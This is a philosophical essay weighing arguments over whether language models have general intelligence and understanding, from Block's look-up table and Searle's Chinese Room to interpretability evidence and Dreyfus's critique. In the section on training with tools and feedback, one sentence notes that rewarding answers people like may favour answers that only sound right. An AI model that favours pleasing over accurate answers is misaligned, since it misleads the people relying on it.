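The *Nature* article by Chen and his colleagues relies on much more than small talk. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
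2. The same kind of evidence should count equally for machines.
3. Current language models provide this evidence, and more of it than we ask of most people.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

The first premise resembles Turing's reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem with "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

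As Johnson sets out, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence for the third premise. The first, the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had met the first two. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November is the kind of result the third tier requires, at least in mathematics.

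Some people dispute that the second tier is complete. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that models decide cases like law students rather than judges. Judges sometimes decide for political or policy reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions isn't exposed to those reasons. Another participant replies that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because a brilliant graduate who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake.

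In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, several philosophers criticized the article's replies to objections. The first objection is that models lack autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that models usually act only when a user starts a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner objected that this barely engages with the worry, because general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals when its situation changes, and so an oracle might not be generally intelligent. A commenter at Leiter Reports went further, arguing that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so if a system waits for instructions, the general part of its intelligence belongs to the user.

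A lawyer, however, pursues goals that her clients choose, and doing it well takes intelligence. She has to set intermediate goals, such as which witness to call first, and models also set these when they work through a long task. The oracle lacks final goals of its own. Whether a system needs those to be intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the capacity to reach goals across new situations, it does not obviously include the capacity to choose them.

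The second objection is that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They say that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his. Conner replied that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is about learning from feedback from one's surroundings, which does not require a human body. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body, so it is strange to call the requirement anthropocentric. The word "almost" in the definition allows Chen and colleagues to leave out some tasks, but they need a reason for leaving out physical ones other than that models cannot do them.

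The third objection is that models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and biases. Elisa Freschi complained that this stretches the word "hallucinate", because a model merely picks the wrong statistical correlate and can therefore make errors that no person would. Another commenter at Daily Nous said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where she is likely to be wrong, while a model's errors are unpredictable. David Duffy compared models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that leads people to make things up, and said such deficits do not remove general intelligence.

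The professor knows her weak points and can check them, which makes her more reliable than a model, but this is a difference in degree. Freschi's objection applies to how models produce all their answers, not just hallucinations, because if the wrong answers are only statistical correlates, so are the right ones.

### Block's look-up table

Ned Block gave the classic reason for caring about how a system produces its answers in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which the second person's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine.

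When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. It would give sensible replies for the full hour, whatever the interrogator typed. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

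Block supports this with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. Nobody who knew the method would call him a genius. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but he does not require the system to work the way humans do. If Martians talked and traded with us but processed information very differently, he thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent.

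The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin used the table to argue against Chen and colleagues in his comments at Daily Nous. If a table could do every task that involves a keyboard, then intelligence cannot consist in doing such tasks. He added that inferring intelligence from behaviour is safer with people, because we know that they produce their behaviour in roughly the way we do. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but if she learned that many people had been making convincing imitations, she would be right to stop trusting a glance. Maudlin says that treating machines with the same suspicion is a proper use of evidence, not bias.

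Block argues that his table only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. He is answering the obvious objection that the table would be too large to exist. Block himself cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of these, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

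Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts this but shows that it gives little support to doubts about an actual machine's intelligence. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of likely conversations. The universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and Shieber generously allows 10²⁰⁰. The number of conversations passes that limit after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. An actual machine that can talk sensibly for longer on any topic is therefore doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

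Testers cannot try every conversation, but they can try a sample. Shieber considers a machine that could reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. If testers chose 1,000 conversations at random, its chance of replying sensibly in more than three quarters of them would be about one in 10²⁷. Real judges do not choose at random, so the exact figure is unreliable, but luck is still not a plausible explanation of sustained success.

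The same calculation gives a far tighter limit for a language model. If its weights fill a terabyte, they contain about eight trillion bits, which is too few to store even one bit for every likely message of more than about nine words. Models answer much longer messages that nobody has sent before, so they must generalise, or apply what they learned from some cases to others.

This does not rule out a mixture of memory and tricks. Block himself suggested combining a smaller table with ELIZA's methods, and participants in the discussion at Leiter Reports worried that questions from published tests leak into training data. New problems are the best check. Critics who call models "stochastic parrots" say that the models only recombine patterns from their training text and so, as Johnson explains, must fail on truly new problems. But models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed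 to prove for decades, and they had no stored proof to repeat.

Block also accepted that engineers could build an intelligent machine by giving it ways to learn and solve problems. He said its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own. Language models are more like such a machine than like his table. He thought the table lacked a "richness" of information processing but could not say exactly what this was, so his argument doesn't include a test we could apply to a model.

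Other philosophers have questioned whether the lookup table is a good counterexample. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* points out that someone might produce such a table by automatically rewriting a computer model of a human mind to run faster, and it is not obvious that this rewriting would remove the intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* maintains that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

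Maudlin is not persuaded by arguments about size. When another commenter asked whether a system that worked very differently from people could ever count as intelligent on its results alone, he said no. He added that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being larger than the visible universe. But that assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but it does not show how strongly good answers count as evidence of intelligence.

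### When the mechanism is known

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how a mind produces speech, he argues, so we explain it by intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the next piece of text. In his view, this mechanism already explains the output, so there is no need to add intelligence. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, he says, someone would need evidence of behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

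"Predicting the next token" describes what developers trained the model to do, but explains little about how the model does it. Similarly, we can know that natural selection favoured pigeons that found their way home without knowing whether they steer by the sun, by smell or by the Earth's magnetic field. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing had allowed for this in 1950, when he wanted his game to be open to machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked. Participants at Leiter Reports also pointed out that text prediction does not fully describe the training, since developers also reward correct answers. They added that researchers who look inside models have found signs of planning ahead.

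Vannacci could answer that the details do not matter, because any procedure the weights contain will be a mechanism that explains the behaviour. But then no machine could meet his condition, although he says that machines could in principle have general intelligence. The condition could also rule out human intelligence. Suppose that neuroscientists explained every word a woman says by the activity of her neurons. Nobody would conclude that she had no intelligence, because the neuroscientists would have found out how her intelligence works.

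Some explanations of a performance make it look less intelligent, but others don't. If a student answers every question in an oral examination and the examiner then finds an earpiece, the student looks less impressive. If the examiner instead finds a page of the student's correct working, the student looks as clever as before, although the page explains the answers just as completely. Vannacci therefore can't establish his conclusion just by showing that a mechanism produces the machine's answers. He also needs to show that this particular mechanism undermines the appearance of intelligence, as the earpiece does.

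A more modest version of his point still holds. Developers train models on an immense amount of writing by intelligent people, which gives us a reason to expect intelligent-sounding sentences from the models whether or not they are intelligent. We have no similar reason with a stranger on a train. This is close to Maudlin's point about imitation fruit, and we can use probability theory to say how much difference the training makes.

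### How far the same behaviour supports intelligence

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

Suppose a person and a machine each spend an hour giving good answers to hard questions. Suppose also that each had even odds of being intelligent before the test, and that an intelligent person or machine would do this well with probability 0.9. The two cases then differ only in how likely the performance would be without intelligence. For the person, that probability might be 0.001, because it would mainly require a hidden earpiece or an extraordinary feat of memory. For the machine, a sceptic might put it at 0.3, because the machine has absorbed so much human writing.

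| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the test | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability of the answers if intelligent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the answers if not intelligent | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Odds after the test | 900 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Probability of intelligence after the test | 99.9% | 75% |

After the same hour of answers, there is about one chance in 900 that the person is not intelligent and one chance in four that the machine is not. The rule, the starting odds and the behaviour are the same in both cases, so this is not a double standard. Chen and colleagues can be right that the same kind of evidence should count for machines, and Maudlin can also be right that it may count for less.

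If the sceptic raised the probability of such answers without intelligence from 0.3 to 0.9, the answers would be no evidence at all, and the probability that the machine is intelligent would stay at 50%. If a defender of the models lowered the 0.3 to 0.001, the machine would do as well as the person. Even someone who began at 100 to 1 against the machine would then end at 9 to 1 in its favour. In this example, the dispute therefore depends more on how likely the behaviour would be without intelligence than on the starting odds.

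That number depends heavily on the test. It cannot be very low for Jones and Bergen's games, because ELIZA won 23% of them. Even if intelligent systems typically won 73% of the time, as GPT-4.5 did, one win would only about triple the odds that a system is intelligent. The number should be much smaller for a proof that no one had found before. Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions would expose different ways of faking, so a hundred questions that all leaked into the training data are hardly better than one.

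We need to test a machine on more kinds of task than a person before concluding that it has general intelligence. A person who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also follow a recipe, but the same inference is risky with a machine. Machines' abilities are so uneven that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call their intelligence "strange".

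People disagree about the number partly because they mean different things by intelligence. Shieber contrasts two views. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms by coughing to get out of school. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent.

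Maudlin's view is closer to the first. He attributes intelligence to others when he thinks they are doing something suitably similar to what he does. On that view, any system that solves problems by sufficiently unfamiliar means is not intelligent, so the probability that an unintelligent system gives good answers could stay high however well models perform. Only evidence about how models work could lower that probability. If intelligence is instead a capacity to solve problems, it is much more like fluency. A system can seem to have that capacity through luck, stored answers or outside help, but testers can largely rule these out by setting many new problems in many fields.

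## Whether language models understand what they say

A machine might solve every problem its testers set and still, according to some critics, not understand a word of its own answers. They argue from the nature of meaning:

1. To understand language, a system must connect words with the things the words are about.
2. Text alone does not supply that connection.
3. Developers train language models on text alone.
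4. So language models do not understand language.

The connection in premise 1 is usually called "grounding". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained the problem in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, an example that *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats. Every character she looks up leads to more characters. She might learn which ones go together, but she would never find out that one of them means "horse" unless she could connect some of them with something outside the dictionary.

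### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another by shape alone. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The story might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, and a question might be whether he ate it. With good enough rules, Searle's answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would have no idea that they were about a hamburger. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he could run one and understand nothing. Block's look-up table only gives answers that someone thought of in advance,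 but Searle's objection also applies to programs that work out new ones.

Searle later argued more formally that programs work on the form of symbols, minds have contents, and form does not determine content. According to SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, the last claim holds because the same formal system has endlessly many interpretations. For example, suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, each trying to collect three that add up to 15. This game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, so a program that plays one also plays the other, and nothing in the program determines which game it is about.

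The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man does not understand the story but say he is only one part of a system that does, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. Searle answered that if the man memorised all the rules and did the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding inside him. Suppose someone asks him in English for his favourite food, and he says hamburgers. Someone else asks in Chinese, and he follows the rules and writes the characters for dumplings. The rules give replies that express different tastes and memories from his own, so his statement that he understands nothing is evidence about him, not about whatever the rules produce. A letter in The New York Review of Books makes a similar point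 against Searle, describing the systems reply as an unmysterious distinction between levels. The reply shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow from the man's ignorance, but not that the system understands.

Searle accepted that some machines could understand, since he thought the brain was such a machine. He held that any other machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, but he did not specify those powers. His argument therefore gives us no property to look for when judging whether a new machine understands.

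### The octopus and the parrot

Searle's argument covers all programs. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower one about learning from text. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk easily, and when A describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, it can reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help her because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

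Bender and Koller predicted from this that systems trained only on text will fail when they have to reason about things in a new situation. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that, even if the octopus never fails, it intended nothing by its praise, and A found the praise meaningful only because she supplied the meaning herself.

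The prediction has held up badly, since language models now give sensible advice about fending off bears with sticks. Bender could reply that the models were trained on survival manuals, while the octopus overheard only two people. But if that explains the difference, enough text does supply much of what the octopus lacked. The models' success doesn't affect the conclusion about meaning, because no performance could refute it.

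Bender and three colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that, in their view, recombine text without reference to meaning. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the group's claim that a model's text rests on no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Researchers can check part of this claim, whether a network models the world, by looking inside it. The review *Machine understanding* (Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. Another network learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. A network can therefore come to model what lies behind its training sequences, though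 not always accurately.

Premise 2 has another weakness. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet people can talk about him because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him. Some philosophers argue that language models join the same chain when they learn from what people wrote. Critics answer that models can't join it because they lack communicative intentions or because they lack senses, whereas a schoolgirl who reads about Napoleon has at least seen men, hats and horses.

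### Fault lines and language games

Bender has kept her position as the models have improved. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) describe these systems as probabilistic automation, "fundamentally different from human cognition", and deny that chatbots answer questions. Some people cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that concepts do not require any particular sense. Bender (2026) objects in lecture slides that comparing deafblind people to language models dehumanises them. This moral objection does not settle whether the argument about concepts works. A more direct reply is that Keller had touch, taste and smell, so her case does not show that someone could have concepts with no senses at all.

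*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the most detailed recent list of differences. It divides human judgement into seven stages and identifies a "fault line" at each.

| Fault line | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
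| Parsing | Divide a scene into objects, people and intentions | Divide text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive sense of how objects and people behave | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
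| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must always produce an output |
| Value | Make judgements that express what they care about and that have consequences for them | Predict likely words, with nothing at stake |

A model's output can be described as a random walk on a graph, in which each word leads to the next with a certain probability. Like "predicting the next token", this description leaves out how the model calculates the probabilities, and any understanding would have to be in that calculation. A model's faults of motivation and value matter for whether it is a person or deserves trust as a colleague, but they matter less for whether it knows what a pump is.

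The faults of causality and metacognition are more relevant, and there is evidence against the strong versions of both. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Researchers described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated an internal feature, or pattern of activity, that represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and this had activated features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. In this case, the model's answer depended on an internal link between the disease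 and its symptoms. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can still point to experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causes.

On metacognition, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true statements from false ones. However, *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that Bürger and colleagues (2024) used the activity in one middle layer of a small model to tell, with 94% accuracy, whether a statement was true. Although a model must always produce a token, it can produce the words "I don't know".

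Quattrociocchi and colleagues also coin the word "Epistemia" for situations where people accept a plausible answer instead of evaluating the evidence. They stress that this can happen even when the answer is correct. This is a reasonable worry about users, but it does not depend on whether models understand, because a patient can just as passively accept the word of a doctor who understands the illness well.

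Fenoglio would regard evidence from inside a model as irrelevant. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, or "language games", in which people can correct one another. Fenoglio finds three asymmetries when a person talks to a model. Only the person decides whether an output is correct, only people are responsible for the consequences, and an output has no standing until someone takes it up. On his view, a richer internal model of the world would not change this, because it would only give people a better representation to interpret.

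Fenoglio's view explains well why nobody can hold a model to a promise, but it is less convincing about what a system understands. If a professional body strikes off an engineer, her calculations lose their official standing, but she understands bridges as well as she did the day before. Fenoglio could reply that the engineer learned about bridges as a member of the practice, when others could hold her to account. Developers also correct models during training, though he would presumably say this adjusts a model without holding it to account.

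### The case for attributing beliefs and desires

Grzankowski and colleagues defend models against two types of debunking argument, one of which relies on failures. If a student passes her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers. Critics reason similarly when a model fails on a slight variation of a task it had solved. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the principle but think that people apply it too quickly. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters, so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

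The other type of argument relies on where the behaviour comes from. Vannacci, for example, argues that text prediction already explains a model's answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if prediction and reasoning are competing explanations and prediction is the better one. Often they do not compete, because one way to predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to work through the logic. Some critics claim instead that understanding requires a history of real conversation. They would have to show both that this is true and that training gives models nothing equivalent, and Grzankowski and colleagues think they have shown neither.

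They would attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to models in an undemanding sense, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the causal role of a belief. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They answer objections to their view better than they give positive reasons for it. One of their main reasons is that people readily describe models in these terms but, as they acknowledge, people did the same with ELIZA.

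Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that advanced models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. They start from everyday observations, such as a model answering a question or making a suggestion, and infer mental states from them. They argue that answering implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. When critics object that models lack something, such as a body or motives of their own, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have it or that a mind does not need it.

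Bender and Inie deny that a model answers questions, so the dispute with them begins at the first step. A pocket calculator also gives the right response to "7 × 8", but nobody infers that it believes anything, so Cappelen and Dever need to say what makes a language model different. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression might just be a stronger illusion. The second objection seems right. The range of connected things a model can do is better evidence than the impression it makes.

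### Understanding by degrees

*Understanding Large Language Models* argues that understanding comes in degrees, although much of this debate assumes that a system either understands or does not. It notes that cognitive abilities vary continuously even among people, and that a single failure does not show that an ability is absent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a way to measure the degree of understanding. It defines a word's meaning by the inferences the word permits, and tests a model's grasp of them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone is certain to lose.

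Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that Rex is a dog but only 60% that Rex is an animal, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells it a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if Rex is a dog, and buys one from it for 60p that pays £1 if Rex is an animal. The trader is now 20p ahead. If Rex is a dog, the two £1 payments cancel out. If Rex is some other animal, the trader collects another £1, and if Rex is not an animal, neither ticket pays. The model loses in every case because its probabilities don't reflect the fact that all dogs are animals. The harder it is for traders with limited computing power to find such bets, the better the model understands the words. No agent with limited computing power, including a person, can be completely consistent, so none understands perfectly.

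This gives experimenters something to measure, but it abandons premise 1. Even if the definitions in Harnad's dictionary were perfectly consistent, the reader would not know which character meant "horse". Someone who thinks understanding requires grounding will therefore say the test measures only part of understanding.

### Training on images, tools and results

Premise 3, that developers train language models on text alone, was true of the models Bender and Koller discussed but is false of today's leading models. Developers also train these models on images, with tools such as search engines, and with feedback on whether their answers succeed.

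Images can supply information that text tends to leave out. In one psychological test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed this test but failed when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports a finding by Pi and colleagues (2025) that models avoided many mistakes of this type when the text spelled out what transparency implied. The models apparently had more trouble with the implications of transparency than with reasoning about beliefs.

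Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that a model receives images as numbers prepared by another trained component, and that it does not move around and explore. Searle had answered a similar proposal, to put the program in a robot with a camera, by saying that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. But the brain receives visual information only as electrical pulses along the optic nerve, and nobody infers from this that people cannot see horses. The lack of exploration is a better objection, because a person can test guesses about an object by turning it over.

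A model can also test some guesses by using tools and seeing the results. When it runs a program it has written, the error message does not depend on how plausible the program looked. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that human judgement is part of a loop that includes feedback from the world. Running a program is also such a loop, although a narrow one, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a letter of condolence will comfort a widow. Developers also reward models for answers that people like, which may include answers that only sound right. Huili Chen and colleagues add that training on text from other models weakens a model's connection with the world.

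The original argument therefore no longer applies to the leading models. Its defenders now have to claim that a connection through images, tools and results is too weak or the wrong kind. Searle's and Fenoglio's arguments do not depend on premise 3. Searle's conclusion covers every program, however it was trained, and Fenoglio's covers every system that has no place in human practices of accountability.

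### Advice about an unfamiliar pump

Suppose a farmer owns a water pump that her late neighbour made from scrap and that nobody has ever written about. It runs well for twenty minutes, then the flow drops, and after an hour's rest it works again. She describes it to a language model and sends photographs. The model suggests that the rubber suction hose softens as it warms, so the pump sucks it flat. It predicts that the flow will hold if she keeps the hose cool with wet sacking, and when she tries this, the flow holds.

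| Account | Does the model understand the pump? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding is an ability | Yes, if it also copes with changes to the problem | It solved a new problem and predicted what a change would do |
| Understanding is having the right internal model | Yes, if researchers find one and it produced the advice | The advice alone is only indirect evidence |
| *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* | To some degree | It drew correct inferences about rubber, heat and suction |
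| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | It answered the question, so it knows and believes something about the hose |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | Provisionally, in an undemanding sense | It seems to have beliefs about the hose, and no debunking argument rules them out |
| Bender and Koller | No, if it learned only from text | The farmer supplied the meaning |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | No | It produced likely words without evaluating them |
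| Fenoglio | No | The farmer judges the advice and answers for the result |
| Searle | No | It only runs a program |

Some philosophers think understanding also requires the right experiences. Huili Chen and colleagues present this requirement as most plausible for understanding another person's grief and much less plausible for understanding pumps.

Researchers could settle whether the language model has the right internal model of its subject. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its subject and supports reliable predictions. He thinks deep learning systems often have this, but fall short of the scientific ideal because they don't unify their knowledge very well. Queloz and Beckmann look for "sound circuitry", internal connections that match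 how the subject works and control the output. In the pump's case, researchers might find features for heat and soft rubber that lead to one for a collapsed hose. If they suppressed the soft rubber feature, the language model should suggest a different cause, such as a blocked filter.

Queloz and Beckmann also warn that a model usually reaches an answer through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. In twenty searches of GPT-2, an old model, researchers found several circuits that could each do the same task and had few connections in common. A mechanic who diagnoses a fault correctly can probably also explain it and say whether a longer hose would make it worse. It is riskier to assume this of a model that gets the diagnosis right, so the farmer should ask it those questions separately.

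Bender and Inie might advise the farmer to stop asking what the model understands and to think of it as pattern-matching automation. Queloz and Beckmann reply that she would still have to distinguish patterns in how pumps work from patterns in how people write about pumps, which is the distinction she was using "understand" to make.

Suppose the farmer had received the same advice by telephone from a mechanic, who could not touch the pump either. Searle would say that the mechanic understands because her brain has the right causal powers, and Fenoglio would say that she understands because others can hold her to what she says. Neither difference between the mechanic and the model has to affect the quality of their advice, about this fault or others. So even if Searle or Fenoglio is right about understanding, the model could be as good as the mechanic at solving problems, which is what intelligence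 means here. The claims of Quattrociocchi and colleagues about causes and uncertainty challenge the model's intelligence more seriously. If they are right, the model's advice should fail on faults that the mechanic could diagnose, and the farmer could find that out.

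## Whether intelligence requires a body, a life or a soul

The mechanic who diagnosed the farmer's pump by telephone could not touch it, but she had learned her trade by handling other pumps. Some critics of AI think no machine without a body could acquire that kind of skill. Others hold that only living things have minds, and still others that intelligence is a power of a whole person with a body and a soul.

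Critics who say that intelligence requires a body, a life or a soul can all point to real facts about how human intelligence arises, but what causes intelligence in humans may not be required for every intelligence. Many children learn to count on their fingers, for example, but a woman who learned that way can still count if she later loses her hands, and a pocket calculator can count without ever having had hands. To show that a machine needs a body, critics have to name something a body does for problem-solving that nothing else could do.

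### Know-how that nobody can write down

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers were mostly trying to write human knowledge down as facts and rules. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, illustrates Dreyfus's objection with the word "hot". A program needs one rule for "hot" meaning high in temperature and another for "hot" meaning spicy. People usually just see which meaning fits, but the program needs a further rule to choose, perhaps to pick "spicy" when the text mentions a peppery dish. A text about Mexican food might also warn that the plate is hot, though, so the programmer has to add a rule about when to apply that rule, and so on without end.

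Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, describes the general difficulty as deciding which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has fought with the owner. Nobody could list all such facts in advance. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus replied that the program would then have to recognise which description applied, which would again require knowing which facts were relevant, and so on without end.

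His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act intelligently in everyday life, one has to notice which facts are relevant.
2. No set of explicit rules can pick out the relevant facts in every situation.
3. People notice them because their bodies, needs and practised skills make some things stand out.
4. So a machine without a body and needs very like ours cannot act intelligently in our world.

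Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty for the third premise. Both philosophers started from how the world appears to someone acting in it. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher feels drawn to open a window and ignores the chalk dust in the corner, without first listing what is in the room. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also studied how people become experts. They found that chess beginners follow rules (for example, a rook is usually worth more than a bishop), while grandmasters see a good move at a glance because they have met thousands of similar positions.

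The computer scientist Peter Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, makes a similar case against today's systems. He relies on tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot put into words. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of it:

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
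- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, but Denning says they still did not give programs enough background to be experts. He attributes the failure to what he calls the representation problem. A computer can process only what is physically encoded, and we cannot encode knowledge that we cannot articulate.

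### Machines that learn by practice

Dreyfus was largely right about rules. But his second premise and Denning's representation problem count against a machine only if someone has to give it the rules, and machines can now learn skills that nobody has written down.

Chess shows the change from programs that relied mainly on search to programs that rely much more on trained networks. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Brey could reasonably say that this told us little about expertise in medicine or economics, where a machine cannot search through the possibilities in that way. Twenty years later DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of the game and had it play 44 million games against itself. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost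 6, although it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second. It still searched, but it depended much more on a trained network's estimates of which positions were promising. Although AlphaZero had no body, this way of playing is close to how Dreyfus described a grandmaster's.

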